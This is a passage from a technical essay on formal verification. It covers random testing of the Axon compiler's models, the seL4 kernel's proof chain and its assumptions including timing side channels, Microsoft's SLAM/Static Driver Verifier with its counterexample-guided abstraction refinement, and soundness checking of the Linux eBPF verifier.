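Csmith-style random programs test the compiler as a whole. The structure of a verified compiler also allows its unverified parts to be tested separately, as Rinard did with Axon. Axon's proof uses a formal model of assembly instructions. Rinard's test script generated random sequences of 6 to 32 instructions, calculated the result from the model, ran the same sequence on a real ARM processor and compared the final states. The original model was a logical statement that a computer could not run, so the coding agent first wrote an executable version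 and proved the two equivalent.

In the first half hour, 6,760 of 8,200 sequences exposed a defect, but these failures had only a few causes. The agent eventually repaired five defects: three in the code that prints instructions, one in the model, and one in both. A further 4,600 sequences then ran without a mismatch.

In the defect that involved both parts, the model compared floating-point numbers by treating their bits as signed integers. This orders positive numbers correctly but reverses the order of negative ones. In hexadecimal, −1.0 begins with BFF0 and −2.0 with C000, so the first is the smaller integer, and the model ranked −1.0 below −2.0. Axon's correctness proofs were valid, but only for a processor that compares numbers this way. The agent corrected the model and then had to change 24 lines of proof.

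Another defect was in a printer, which always wrote the result of certain operations to one particular register, whatever register the instruction named. In the first round, the parser, which reads the source text, rejected all 13.8 million programs that Axon's source printer produced, because the two used different forms for declaring variables. Apparently nobody had ever tested the parser on the printer's output.

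These repairs made the unproved parts of the compiler agree with the machine on the cases Rinard tested, but they did not extend the proof to any new part. He also ran thousands of random programs through the optimisations. These tests could only reveal rejected certificates, because an accepted certificate guarantees a correct translation. The first set of tests led to 13 repairs, including the one to the register allocator described above. Most of the others dealt with correct optimisations that had produced a faulty certificate or that the checker was too strict to accept.

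Axon compiles a small language, and its developer had tried it on only a small set of benchmarks before these tests, so its error rates are weak evidence about a mature compiler like CompCert. The location of the errors is more informative. In both compilers, despite their very different origins, wrong code came from the unverified parts and from the models, and no one has reported any from the verified parts.

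### What tests can show about the lowest model

Testing the lowest model means comparing its predictions with what the machine does. A single mismatch shows that something is wrong, but it doesn't always show what is wrong. Researchers used Csmith to test Frama-C, an analysis tool for C, and found fifty bugs in it. Donaldson notes that Frama-C also exposed bugs in Csmith, which had generated programs with the undefined behaviour it was supposed to avoid.

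Agreement is weaker evidence, because a test covers only the instructions and values it tries. An instruction that adds two 64-bit numbers has $2^{128}$ possible pairs of inputs. At a billion tests per second, trying them all would take about $10^{22}$ years. Rinard's script therefore chose two-thirds of its constants from a list of values likely to cause errors, such as extreme values and numbers next to powers of two. This is a sensible way to find errors, but it depends on someone guessing which values will expose them.

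The faults that tests can find also depend on what the tests compare. Running compiled programs could not have exposed CompCert's incomplete register lists, because the compiler never produced code in which they made a difference. Testing individual instructions could have exposed them, by checking after each instruction whether it had changed a register that the model treats as unchanged. Whole-program tests can still reveal faults in the libraries, the linker or the calling conventions that single-instruction tests would miss.

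Monniaux and Boulmé's main recommendation is to test CompCert's assembly model and calling conventions against the real platform. There is a more detailed public model of ARM processors, which its developers have checked against ARM's own test suite. CompCert cannot simply adopt this model, because CompCert treats a pointer as a block of memory plus a position within the block, while the processor treats a pointer as a plain number. Someone would have to prove that the ARM model refines CompCert's. The ARM model would then become the lowest model in the chain, and the evidence that it matches a real chip would still come from tests.

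## The seL4 kernel: from an abstract specification to the binary

An operating-system kernel has full control of the processor and decides which program runs next and which memory each program may use, so one error in it can undermine every program on the machine. seL4 is a microkernel, a small kernel that leaves most services, including almost all device drivers, to ordinary programs. Klein (2009) gives its size as 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly. Researchers at NICTA, an Australian institute, finished proving the C code correct in July 2009 and later extended the proof up to security properties and down to the machine code.

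### Four descriptions of one kernel

*Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) describes a chain of four levels. The levels differ, for example, in how they represent the kernel's choice of which thread (a running strand of a program) gets the processor next.

| Level | What it describes | How it chooses a thread |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract specification | What each kernel operation does, using sets, lists and trees | Takes any runnable thread, or the idle thread |
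| Executable specification | The algorithms and data structures | Searches queues, starting with the highest priority |
| C code | Pointers, arrays and the exact layout of memory | Does the same search on linked lists |
| Binary | ARM processor instructions | Runs the compiled search |

The developers wrote a prototype in Haskell, and a tool translated it into the executable specification. They could run ordinary programs on the prototype, using a hardware simulator, long before the C code existed. They then wrote the C by hand so that the kernel would run fast.

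Each proof between neighbouring levels is a forward simulation. One step is a complete visit to the kernel, such as a system call, in which a program asks the kernel to do something. Between visits, user programs in the model can change any memory they can reach in any way, so the proof covers malicious programs as well as faulty ones. The engineers mostly worked function by function, showing that each C function does the same job as its counterpart in the level above. They also proved that the C code never fails, for example by following a null pointer, and that every system call finishes.

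The abstract specification lets the scheduler pick the idle thread even when other threads are ready, so a kernel that only ever ran the idle thread would meet this part of the specification. The executable specification rules this out by specifying how the scheduler searches for a thread to run.

Simulation also works between two models at the same level of detail. For the most common kinds of message between programs, seL4 has a hand-optimised "fastpath" that performs the usual checks and updates in a different order. One engineer spent about five person-months proving that its 287 lines do the same thing as the ordinary code.

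### Invariants, errors and effort

A simulation proof usually needs invariants, and for seL4 these took far more work than matching the steps. Klein and colleagues proved more than 150 of them. In the proof from the abstract to the executable specification, invariants accounted for 80% of the effort.

Reusing memory shows why. A program in seL4 can use an object only if it holds a capability, a token that gives it authority over that object. Before the kernel reuses a block of memory, it must be sure that nothing still refers to the objects inside. Searching all of memory would be slow, so the kernel looks at a tree that records which capabilities came from which. If the capability for the block has no descendants in the tree, the kernel goes ahead. This single check is safe because of several invariants:

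- Any object that contains references to others has a capability somewhere.
- Any capability to an object inside the block descends from the block's own capability.
- If one object refers to another, the kernel can find the first by starting from the second.

If the block has no descendants, no capabilities to its objects exist, so by the first invariant those objects contain no references. By the last invariant, the kernel could start from any of these objects and find whatever referred to it. Since the objects contain no references to follow, nothing refers to them either. The engineers also had to show that every other kernel operation preserves these invariants.

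The proof of the executable specification led to about 500 changes in the two specifications, roughly half of them to fix bugs. Typical bugs were missing checks on user input and side effects that broke an invariant halfway through an operation. In the C code, student projects and work on an Intel version had uncovered 16 defects before the main verification work began. The proof uncovered another 144. None of these was a flaw in an algorithm, because the previous proof had already covered the algorithms, but many could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole. For example, the ARM interrupt controller returns 0xFF when no interrupt is waiting, but one piece of code checked for zero.

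| Work | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Designing and writing the kernel | 2.2 |
| General proof tools and libraries | 9 |
| Proof from abstract to executable specification | 8 |
| Proof from executable specification to C | 3 |
| Proof from C to binary | 2 |
| Integrity proof | 0.6 |
| Confidentiality proof, with changes to the kernel and specifications | 3.4 |

The correctness proof down to C took about nine times as much effort as the kernel. Klein and colleagues estimate that a team could repeat the proof for a new kernel in 6 person-years, because it could reuse the tools. According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, the original proof covered 7,500 lines of C and took 200,000 lines of Isabelle script, about 27 lines for each line of code. By 2014 the proofs and specifications had reached 480,000 lines. The team has to repair them whenever the kernel changes, and a local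 optimisation that takes a day to write typically takes two or three days to verify.

### Checking the compiled kernel

The proof down to the C code left the compiler and linker in the trusted base. To avoid having to trust the compiler, the team tried CompCert, which is verified. It compiled seL4 with only small changes to the source, but the resulting kernel crashed at first because the team's linker instructions relied on GCC behavior that the C standard does not guarantee.

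That was easy to repair, but the meaning of C was a harder problem. Kernel code deliberately breaks the C standard in places. For example, seL4 converts integers to pointers when it manages memory. Its developers gave this conversion a definite meaning in their Isabelle model of C, but they understood CompCert's model to treat it as undefined behaviour. In that case, CompCert's theorem would guarantee nothing about the compiled kernel. Proving that the two models agree on seL4 would also have required working across two proof assistants with incompatible logics. In terms of the water tank example, the two proofs would have used different middle models.

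Sewell, Myreen and Klein, in *Translation Validation for a Verified OS Kernel*, instead compare a particular binary with the same Isabelle model of C that the higher-level proof uses. As long as the binary refines that model, neither the model nor GCC has to follow the C standard.

They illustrate the method with a function that averages two unsigned 32-bit integers:

$$\text{avg}(i,j)=(i+j)/2.$$

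GCC turns this into three instructions, which add two registers, shift the result right by one bit and return. A decompiler works out the effect of these instructions from a formal model of the ARM processor and proves its answer:

$$r_0' = (r_1+r_0)\ggg 1,$$

where $\ggg 1$ is the shift. An SMT solver then searches for inputs on which the C function and the machine code give different results. If none exist, the function has passed. Both versions give 0 as the average of $2^{31}$ and $2^{31}$, because the sum no longer fits into 32 bits and wraps round to 0. The check accepts this, since the binary has only to do what the source does.

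Loops require a proof by induction, because a solver cannot follow an unlimited number of repetitions. The tool looks for a point in the machine-code loop and a point in the C loop that the two programs reach in step, and for equations that relate their variables at those points. It then proves that the equations hold on every visit. The tool can also assume facts from the proof above, for example that the C code never follows a null pointer.

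With GCC's modest optimisation setting, -O1, the check succeeded for 234 of 260 functions. It did not cover 21 functions that control the hardware directly and were already outside the C proof, three start-up functions with nested loops, and two fastpath functions that contain hardware operations. With -O2, the setting seL4 normally uses, the check succeeded for 145 of 225 functions, and later for 214 of 266. Most system calls are 15 to 25% slower with -O1 than with -O2.

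Sewell and colleagues found no real compiler bugs, but they did find places where their model of C didn't guarantee what the compiler may assume. A C compiler may assume that pointers to different types of data never refer to the same place in memory, and the earlier proof had not fully checked this. They strengthened the model's checks and replayed the proof almost unchanged.

The check adds its own tools to the trusted base, including two SMT solvers and an unproved conversion of the decompiled functions into the form the solvers use. A later paper, *Formal replay of translation validation for highly optimised c*, describes unfinished work to repeat the check inside Isabelle.

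### Carrying security down the chain

A kernel that correctly implements its specification can still be insecure if the specification is insecure. The team proved two security properties of the abstract specification and used refinement to transfer them to the C code. These properties also extend to the binary, although no single proof assistant checks the whole argument.

Integrity means that a program cannot change anything without permission. The proof uses a policy that sorts programs and their memory into groups and lists what each group may do to the others. If the policy gives a network driver no authority over a motor controller, the integrity theorem shows that no kernel call by the driver can alter the controller's memory. A second theorem shows that the driver cannot acquire more authority than the policy allows, so the integrity theorem still applies at the next call. Both theorems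 concern single steps, so refinement preserves them without further work. Proving them took 7.4 person-months, and Klein and colleagues estimate that a direct proof about the C code would have taken at least ten times the effort.

Confidentiality means that a program cannot obtain information without permission. Proving it requires comparing two runs of the kernel. The runs start from states that look the same to a group $P$, and also to the currently running group if that group is allowed to affect $P$. The states may differ in every other respect. After one step from each, the resulting states must still look the same to $P$.

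The team removed every choice whose outcome a group could observe, because refinement could otherwise destroy this property, as it does in the Refinement Paradox. They turned the abstract specification into a template with gaps where the choices had been, and filled the gaps with simplified versions of what the executable specification does. The original specification remains another way to fill the template, so developers can still try different schedulers.

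The kernel's scheduler also had to change. Under the old one, one group's activity could affect when another ran, revealing something about the first. The new scheduler gives the groups turns in a fixed order. Making the specification deterministic and repairing the proofs took 18.5 person-months, almost as much effort as the 20.4 spent on the confidentiality proof.

The theorem also applies only if all interrupts except the timer's are turned off, so device drivers must keep checking whether their devices need attention. In addition, no group may have the authority to destroy something it shares with another, because the other group might detect the change.

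### The published assumptions

Klein and colleagues list what the proofs take for granted:

- **Hardware.** The processor and memory behave as the model describes.
- **Start-up code.** About 1,200 lines leave the kernel in a valid state before the proof begins.
- **Assembly code.** Handwritten routines correctly save and restore registers when the kernel switches between programs.
- **Caches and address translation.** The kernel clears stored copies of data and addresses when it should. Engineers tested this code but did not prove it.
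- **Direct memory access.** Devices do not write to memory on their own. The security proofs in effect require this feature to be off, since a device could otherwise bypass the kernel's checks.

Real hardware has contradicted the model at least once. On one development board, interrupts often arrived after the kernel had switched them off, which is impossible in the model. Anyone who trusted the model would have concluded that the code for handling such interrupts was useless and deleted it. Klein and colleagues suggest adding the faulty behaviour to the model, the same kind of repair that CompCert's developers made to theirs.

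### Spectre, Meltdown and time

The Meltdown and Spectre attacks, made public in January 2018, exploit processor behavior that seL4's models omit. To save time, a processor starts work before determining whether it is needed or allowed, and discards the results if it is not. Data fetched during that work can remain in the cache, a small, fast memory, and a program can detect this by timing its own reads.

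In Meltdown, a program tries to read kernel memory. An affected processor, usually one of Intel's, blocks the read, but it may already have used the value to choose which other piece of memory to fetch. The program then times a read of each candidate, and the fast read shows which piece was fetched and therefore what the value was. In Spectre, the attacker makes the processor guess wrongly, so that another program's code briefly runs along a path it should not take and leaves a similar trace.

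Meltdown depends on the kernel's memory being mapped into the attacker's address space, where only the processor's permission check protects it. seL4 maps its memory into every address space to avoid memory faults inside the kernel, and the team had proved this mapping as an invariant. This is harmless in the model because user programs have no permission to read that region.

Neither Meltdown nor Spectre made a theorem false. The confidentiality theorem compares the registers and memory that a group $P$ may read, and these still hold the values it predicts. The model's state leaves out the cache's contents and the time, so two states can look identical to $P$ in the model but different to a real program with a clock. Meltdown on Intel processors was outside the theorem's scope, because the Intel version of seL4 has no confidentiality proof. Spectre is harder to exclude on such grounds, because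 it also affects many ARM processors, the family for which the team first proved confidentiality.

Klein and colleagues had warned of this gap in 2014, writing that their models omitted time and included little about caches, so the theorem could not rule out leaks through either. They also explained that the proof would catch a hidden channel if the kernel read some piece of hardware state and passed on the value, because that value would appear in the specification as an unexplained choice and the proof would fail. It would not reveal a channel through state that the kernel never reads.

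The seL4 model had no variable for the timing differences that Spectre exploits, so a measurement could not have corrected it the way one could have corrected the wrong inlet value in the water tank model. Tests that compare registers and memory after each instruction would pass on a processor vulnerable to Spectre, because the attack leaves those values correct. The team did analyse the longest time each system call can take, but that limit still allows shorter times to vary with a secret.

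Later work on seL4 aims at time protection, preventing one program from affecting how long another takes. A kernel can do this by clearing small caches when it switches between programs, giving each program its own part of the larger ones, and making every switch take the same time. A proof can show that a program's timing depends only on things other programs cannot influence, without predicting the exact number of processor cycles, provided the hardware model includes everything that affects timing and the kernel can reset or divide each of those things. In a comment on microkerneldude's *seL4 on RISC-V verified to binary code* (2021), the seL4 researcher Gernot Heiser said this verification was ongoing and that the work was more a proof of concept than a kernel ready for production.

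### What the proofs cover in 2026

Each proof applies to a particular version of the kernel on a particular type of processor. Andronick warns in *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?* that downloading seL4 does not by itself give someone a verified kernel. The project's list, *Verified Configurations*, showed the following in May 2026.

| Processor | Completed proofs | Gaps and work in progress |
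|---|---|---|
| 32-bit ARM (Sabre Lite board) | C code, binary, integrity, confidentiality, system set-up | No hypervisor mode |
| 32-bit ARM as a hypervisor | C code | No security proofs listed |
| 64-bit ARM as a hypervisor | C code | Integrity in progress |
| 64-bit RISC-V | C code, integrity, confidentiality | Fastpath in progress |
| 64-bit Intel-type (x86) | C code | Fastpath not covered |

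seL4 can act as a hypervisor, which runs whole operating systems, such as Linux, as guests. On both kinds of ARM processor, there is a proof of its C code in this role, but the proofs that it keeps guests separate are not yet complete. *seL4 on RISC-V Verified to Binary Code* (Heiser, 2021) announced a proof down to the machine code for RISC-V, but the project's list does not include that proof.

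None of the verified configurations covers start-up or the hardware that restricts which memory a device can reach. That hardware could make direct memory access safer, but the assumption about devices remains until someone adds the hardware to the model. Time protection is not among the listed verified properties either. Work continues on a version that gives tasks of different importance guaranteed shares of processor time. Proofcraft, a company that maintains and extends the proofs, is developing a verified multicore arrangement in which each core runs its own copy of the kernel.

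## Windows device drivers: abstractions built and refined by counterexamples

seL4 keeps almost all device drivers outside the kernel. Windows runs many of them inside it, and hardware companies around the world write them. Ball, Bounimova and colleagues (2006), in *Thorough Static Analysis of Device Drivers*, cite research that blames drivers for 85% of system crashes in Windows XP. Proving each driver by hand, as the seL4 team did for its kernel, would cost far too much. Microsoft wanted a tool that could build a simple model from a driver's C code, with no help from the programmer, and prove that the driver follows the kernel's rules.

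Microsoft researchers began the SLAM project in early 2000, according to *SLAM and Static Driver Verifier* (Ball, Cook and colleagues, 2004). SLAM relies on counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR). It is the engine inside the Static Driver Verifier (SDV), which Microsoft shipped to driver developers.

### The CEGAR loop

Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, in *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement* (2000), automated the method for hardware at about the same time as the SLAM team did for C programs. In both cases the loop has four steps:

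1. **Abstract.** Build a simple model that allows every behaviour of the detailed one.
2. **Model-check.** Search all the states the simple model can reach. If none is bad, stop, because the property holds for the detailed model too.
3. **Replay.** Otherwise, take a path to a bad state and look for a matching path in the detailed model. If there is one, stop and report a real violation.
4. **Refine.** If there isn't one, work out why, change the abstraction to exclude the path, and go back to step 1.

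For a finite system, replay is a short calculation. Let the path be $\hat s_1,\dots,\hat s_n$, and write $h^{-1}(\hat s)$ for the group of detailed states that $\hat s$ represents. Then compute

$$T_1=h^{-1}(\hat s_1)\cap S_0,\qquad T_{i+1}=R(T_i)\cap h^{-1}(\hat s_{i+1}),$$

where $R(T)$ contains every state that is one step from a state in $T$. Provided that no group mixes good and bad states, the path is spurious exactly when some $T_i$ is empty.

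In an example from Clarke and colleagues, the detailed states are numbered 1 to 12 and grouped in threes, and the simple model has a path through all four groups. Replaying that path on the detailed states gives $\{1,2,3\}$, $\{4,5,6\}$, $\{9\}$ and then the empty set, because state 9 has no step into the last group. The simple model allowed that step because state 7, in the same group as 9, has one, but the system never reaches state 7. The refinement therefore has to separate 7 from 9.

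State 8 is also unreachable but has no step into the last group, so it could go with either. Choices like this make it NP-hard to find the split that adds the fewest groups, so an efficient general method is unlikely. Clarke and colleagues use a faster method that puts states like 8 with states like 7. The resulting model may have more groups than necessary, but it still excludes the spurious path.

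They tried the loop on a Fujitsu multimedia processor. Fujitsu's engineers had simplified the design by hand to about 500 registers, but two other model checkers still could not handle it. The new tool needed three refinements and found a bug that nobody had noticed.

### Predicates and Boolean programs

C programs are harder because their call stacks can grow without limit and SLAM treats integers as unbounded. SLAM therefore uses predicate abstraction, which puts two states in the same group if they are at the same point in the program and agree on every chosen predicate. A predicate is a statement, such as $x>0$, that is either true or false in each state.

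SLAM's simple model is a Boolean program. It has the same branches, loops and procedure calls as the C program, but all its variables are true or false, and each stands for a predicate. If SLAM tracks only whether a lock is held, a driver with 100,000 lines becomes a Boolean program with about 200,000 states, which a model checker can search easily.

Each C statement $S$ becomes an update of the Boolean variables. Suppose $b$ stands for the predicate $\varphi$. The weakest precondition $wp(S,\varphi)$ is the least demanding condition that, if true before $S$, guarantees $\varphi$ afterwards. For an assignment $x:=e$, it is $\varphi$ with $e$ in place of $x$. A theorem prover then determines the update:

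- $b$ becomes true if the current Boolean values imply $wp(S,\varphi)$.
- $b$ becomes false if they imply $wp(S,\neg\varphi)$.
- Otherwise, $b$ may become either.

For example, let $\varphi$ be $x>0$ and let $S$ add 1 to $x$. The weakest precondition is $x+1>0$. If $b$ is true, it stays true. If $b$ is false, $x$ could be 0 or −5, so the Boolean program allows $b$ to become true or stay false. It also allows both branches of an "if" whose condition the predicates don't determine. These choices make it an over-approximation.

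### Proving that a driver alternates its lock calls

A spin lock prevents two processors from changing the same data at once. A driver must acquire and release it alternately, because a driver that tries to acquire a lock it already holds will wait forever. To check this rule, SLAM adds a variable to the driver to record whether the lock is held. It also adds a call to an error routine wherever the driver would break the rule. The driver obeys the rule if it can never reach the error routine.

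*A Decade of Software Model Checking with SLAM* (Ball, Levin and Rajamani, 2011) works through a routine like the one below. In the Boolean programs, $L$ means that the lock is held and $b$ means that $x>0$.

| Step | Driver routine | First Boolean program | Second Boolean program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The lock is free | $L$ is false | $L$ is false, $b$ is true or false |
| 2 | If $x>0$, acquire the lock | Acquire or skip | If $b$, acquire |
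| 3 | Use a buffer | Do nothing | Do nothing |
| 4 | If $x>0$, release the lock | Release or skip | If $b$, release |

The first program tracks only the lock, since the rule mentions nothing else. It can skip step 2 and then release a lock it doesn't hold, so the model checker reports an error. SLAM replays this path on the C code and collects the conditions the path requires. Skipping step 2 requires $\neg(x>0)$, while releasing the lock in step 4 requires $x>0$. Nothing changes $x$ in between, so no input can satisfy both, and the counterexample is spurious.

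SLAM adds the predicate $x>0$ and builds the second program, which acquires and then releases the lock if $b$ is true and does neither if $b$ is false. The error routine is unreachable in both cases, so the C routine obeys the rule for every value of $x$.

### Where new predicates come from

The missing predicate was easy to find here because it appeared in both branch conditions. When assignments are involved, SLAM has to work out how they affect the conditions. Ball and colleagues give an example from a driver for a PCI device, which comes down to this loop:

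1. Acquire the lock.
2. Set *old* to $n$.
3. If a request is waiting, release the lock, process the request and add 1 to $n$.
4. If $n\ne old$, go back to step 1.
5. Release the lock.

If the Boolean program tracks only the lock, it can skip step 3, return to step 1 and acquire the lock twice. We can test this path by working backwards from its end. Returning from step 4 to step 1 requires $n\ne old$. Before step 2, this requirement becomes $n\ne n$, which is never true. The path is therefore impossible, and the predicate needed to exclude it is $n\ne old$.

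With this predicate, step 2 makes $n\ne old$ false, and adding 1 to $n$ makes it true. The driver therefore repeats the loop only if it has released the lock, which completes the proof.

The spurious path also requires that no request is waiting, but that requirement isn't part of the contradiction. *SLAM2* (Ball, Bounimova and colleagues, 2010) describes an improved engine that uses an SMT solver to find a small subset of the requirements that conflict on their own. The engine takes predicates only from that subset, which matters because each new predicate can double the number of states.

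Kenneth McMillan proposed using interpolants instead. If we cut an impossible path in two, an interpolant is a formula that follows from the first part, contradicts the second, and mentions only variables that both parts use. For example, if we cut the loop's path after step 2, $n=old$ is an interpolant. Blast, a model checker from Berkeley, uses interpolants to track each predicate only in the part of the program where it is needed.

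### Why the loop may never finish

Every Boolean program SLAM builds allows all the behaviours of the C program, so a proof from any round is valid, but this doesn't guarantee that SLAM will ever find one. In a finite system, refinement must end because each round splits at least one group of states, and every group must contain at least one state. Clarke and colleagues prove that their loop always finishes with a proof or a real counterexample for properties whose violations are paths or repeating cycles.

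No such guarantee is possible for programs in general, because the underlying problem is undecidable. Consider a program that sets $p$ and $q$ to 0, adds 1 to both any number of times, then subtracts 1 from both until $p$ is 0. It then reports an error if $q\ne 0$, but this can't happen because $p$ and $q$ are always equal.

Suppose the model checker produces a false path that goes up once and down once. Working backwards from $q\ne 0$, the tool finds that $q\ne 1$ must hold before the subtraction, so it adds the predicate $q=1$. The next false path goes up twice and down twice, and leads the tool to add $q=2$. This can continue for ever, because each new predicate excludes one path and leaves longer ones. The predicate $p=q$ would exclude all these paths, but the backward calculations never produce it, because they only replace $q$ with $q-1$ or $q+1$. Interpolation might find it, though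 other interpolants would also exclude each path. On a real computer $q$ has finitely many values, but refinement could still take billions of rounds.

SLAM can also get stuck on a single path. To save time, it computes only an approximation of the best Boolean program, so a path it has already ruled out can come back. SLAM2 then searches that path for further contradictions and gives up if it finds no new predicates. A time limit stops any check that runs too long.

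### Results on Windows drivers

In the 2006 study, Ball and colleagues ran SDV on 126 drivers averaging 12,000 lines each. The drivers had been in use for years, and Windows kernel experts had reviewed them. SDV reported 206 defects. The team had investigated 65 of these with the drivers' developers, and 53 were real.

One was in the parallel port driver, which Microsoft also published as sample code. If Windows sent the driver a request to close the port just as the user removed it, for example by undocking a laptop, the driver called the kernel twice to mark the same request as complete. After the first call, the kernel may already have given the request's memory to another thread, so the second call can corrupt unrelated data. Testers would have found this timing very hard to produce on purpose.

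The study measured speed on 26 sample drivers and 64 rules, a total of 1,664 checks. About 93% ended in a pass. More than half of these passes didn't need the loop, because no chain of calls in the driver led to the error routine. When the loop ran and reached an answer, the check took a median of 17 seconds and an average of 101 seconds, with an average of 5.6 rounds. SDV tracked about eight predicates at each point in the program. Another 64 checks reached the 33-minute time limit.

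Ball and colleagues compared the old and new engines in 2010 on 69 drivers that use the older of two Windows driver interfaces.

| | SDV 1.6, old engine | SDV 2.0, old engine | SDV 2.0, SLAM2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks | 4,692 | 5,727 | 5,727 |
| Checks with no useful result | 285 (6%) | 123 (2.1%) | 187 (3.3%) |
| Defects reported | 157 | 564 | 512 |
| False defects | 31 (19.7%) | 51 (9%) | 2 (0.4%) |

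Their headline claim is that false alarms fell from 25.7% to under 4%. Each figure appears to be the sum of the second and last rows, although one is a share of all checks and the other a share of reported defects. The rows are more informative separately. The proportion of false defects halved before the engine changed, when the team improved the rules and its model of Windows. On drivers for the newer interface, the proportion fell from 25% to zero between the two releases with either engine.

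The 0.4% may also overstate the tool's accuracy, because some of the test drivers contained deliberately planted defects. Ball, Levin and Rajamani put false errors at 10% for SDV 2.0 on drivers for the older interface. They also describe a run of 8,000 checks on 100 drivers totaling 450,000 lines. It took about 30 hours on an eight-core machine and gave useful results in over 97% of cases. During the development of Windows 7, SDV found 270 real bugs in 140 drivers that all the other tools had already checked. Microsoft required its own Windows 7 drivers to pass SDV before they shipped.

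Microsoft has since stopped supporting SDV. According to Microsoft's *Static Driver Verifier Concepts*, the driver kit for Windows 24H2 leaves it out, and developers who still want it must download an older kit. CodeQL, which lets developers query source code as a database, has replaced it as the main analysis tool. The Windows hardware certification programme requires CodeQL, according to Microsoft's *Static Driver Verifier*. A CodeQL query can find many bugs, but an empty result shows only that nothing matched the query, whereas an SDV pass was a claim about every path through the driver. Academic verifiers for C such as CPAchecker and Ultimate Automizer use CEGAR, and researchers have adapted it to neural networks.

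### What an SDV pass takes for granted

SDV checks only the rules that someone has written, and none of them requires the driver to make its device work. The simplified lock rule used above would pass a routine that acquires the lock and never releases it, because the rule flags only a second acquire or an unmatched release. Rules about the more complex parts of Windows were hard to get right, and kernel experts often disagreed about the details. Ball, Levin and Rajamani recall a senior manager saying early on that it took a PhD to write a rule. By 2009 the team had guidelines that let other engineers and summer interns write them, and formal verification experts had written only 60 of the more than 210 rules in SDV 2.0.

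Writing rules also improved the newer driver interface, because the two developed together. If a rule was awkward to express, the designers tried to change the interface. SDV gave a definite answer for practically every driver that used the newer interface.

A driver interacts with Windows as it runs, so SDV surrounds it with a hand-written model of Windows. One part of the model calls the driver's routines as the operating system would. The other replaces the kernel functions that the driver calls with short stand-ins. For example, the stand-in for a function that allocates a hardware channel returns either "success" or "insufficient resources", and SLAM explores both. If the real function could also return a third value, SLAM would not explore what the driver does with it. The simple model would still be a sound abstraction of the driver together with the model of Windows, but not of the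 driver running on Windows itself. The wrong inlet figure for the water tank caused the same problem.

Errors in this model are easier to notice when it allows too much, because SDV then reports a false defect, a developer complains, and the team corrects the model. If the model allows too little, SDV reports a pass and nobody has a reason to look. The team planted bugs in drivers to test the rules, but such tests cover only mistakes that someone thought of.

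SLAM also assumes that the driver's C code has no wild pointers, which refer to memory they shouldn't. A write through one could change the record of whether the lock is held, and SLAM would miss the change. Its 2006 version also treated integers as unlimited in size. On a real machine $x+1$ can wrap round to 0, so a branch that requires $x+1<x$ can run. With unlimited integers that condition is never true, so a real violation could be classified as spurious during replay.

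SLAM also analyses one thread at a time. Suppose the PCI driver's counter $n$ were shared between two threads. One thread could release the lock and start processing a request. The other could then acquire the lock, copy $n$ into its own *old*, and find no request waiting. If the first thread then added 1 to $n$, the second would find $n\ne old$ and try to acquire the lock it already held. SLAM's single-thread proof would not rule this out.

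Finally, the tool itself can be wrong. While building SLAM2, Ball and colleagues found that the old engine sometimes removed too many steps from the Boolean program, so it could pass a driver without a valid proof. They call this "false verification" and consider it a real but little acknowledged problem. In 64 checks where the old engine reported a pass, SLAM2 ran out of time or memory. They had strong evidence that the old passes were unjustified but did not investigate each one. They also compared SLAM2 with Yogi, another Microsoft engine, and found eight checks where Yogi passed a driver that had a real defect.

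Running two engines exposes such errors only when their results differ. A stronger remedy is to make the tool output a proof that a small, separate checker can verify. A recent design for the Linux kernel produces such a proof each time it refines an abstraction.

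## The Linux eBPF verifier: a simple analysis, refined by proofs that a small checker accepts

Linux has a system called eBPF that lets users add small programs to a running kernel, for example to filter network traffic or monitor other software. Because these programs run inside the kernel, a stray write could crash the machine or give an attacker control of it. A part of the kernel called the eBPF verifier therefore checks, before each program runs, that the program finishes and uses only memory it is allowed to use.

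Microsoft's Static Driver Verifier ran on a developer's computer and could take half an hour to check one rule. The eBPF verifier has to be fast because it runs on the production machine whenever someone loads a program. The program's author may be hostile, so wrongly accepting a program can create a security hole.

### Intervals and known bits

An eBPF program computes with 11 registers of 64 bits each. *Detecting Empty Abstractions and Pruning Dead Paths in the Linux eBPF Verifier* (Vishwanathan, Narayana and Nagarakatte, 2026) explains that the verifier replaces the exact contents of each register with four intervals and a record of known bits. There are four intervals because a program can read a register as signed or unsigned, and can use all 64 bits or only the lower 32. The record marks each bit as 0, 1 or unknown (x), so 01x0 stands for 4 and 6.

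The verifier goes through the program one instruction at a time. If a register lies between 2 and 6, adding 10 changes its interval to 12 to 16. At a branch, the verifier explores each side separately and narrows the intervals to fit, so 5 to 15 becomes 11 to 15 on the side where the register is greater than 10. It also uses the intervals to tighten the known bits, and the known bits to tighten the intervals. If a register between 2 and 6 has the bits 01x0, its interval shrinks to 4 to 6. The verifier rejects the program if it reaches a memory access that it cannot show to be safe from this information.

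Write $\gamma(a)$ for the set of real values that an abstract value $a$ represents. Suppose an instruction computes $f$, and the verifier's rule for that instruction is $g$. The rule is sound if

$$x_1\in\gamma(a_1)\;\land\;x_2\in\gamma(a_2)\;\Rightarrow\;f(x_1,x_2)\in\gamma(g(a_1,a_2)).$$

This is the step condition for a simulation, applied to a single instruction.

Sound rules can be hard to find. *Comparing the Precision of Abstract Operators in the eBPF Verifier*, by Shachnai, Vishwanathan and colleagues, illustrates this with bitwise AND, which keeps only the bits that are 1 in both inputs. Let $x$ lie between 142 and 145 and $y$ between 13 and 15. Applying AND to each endpoint of $x$'s interval with each endpoint of $y$'s gives results from 1 to 14. But 144 AND 13 is 0, and 143 AND 15 is 15, so the interval from 1 to 14 is too small. The verifier takes the lower bound from the known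 bits and the upper bound from the smaller of the two upper limits. This gives 0 to 15, which is sound, although the results 2 to 11 never occur.

### How Agni checks the rules

For years, the kernel's developers tested these rules but did not prove them. A group at Rutgers University built a tool called Agni, which translates the verifier's C code into logical formulas and uses an SMT solver to look for inputs that break the soundness condition. In *Fixing Latent Unsound Abstract Operators in the eBPF Verifier*, Shachnai, Vishwanathan and colleagues report checking 16 kernel versions, from 4.14 to 5.19, and finding 27 previously unknown bugs. Later patches, written for other reasons, had fixed them.

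The six rules for the 32-bit and 64-bit versions of AND, OR and XOR were unsound when taken alone. They sometimes copied the limits of an unsigned interval into a signed one. For example, with 4-bit numbers, an unsigned interval might run from 5 to 12. The bits for 12 mean −4 when read as signed, so the copied interval runs from 5 to −4 and contains nothing, even though the register holds a value.

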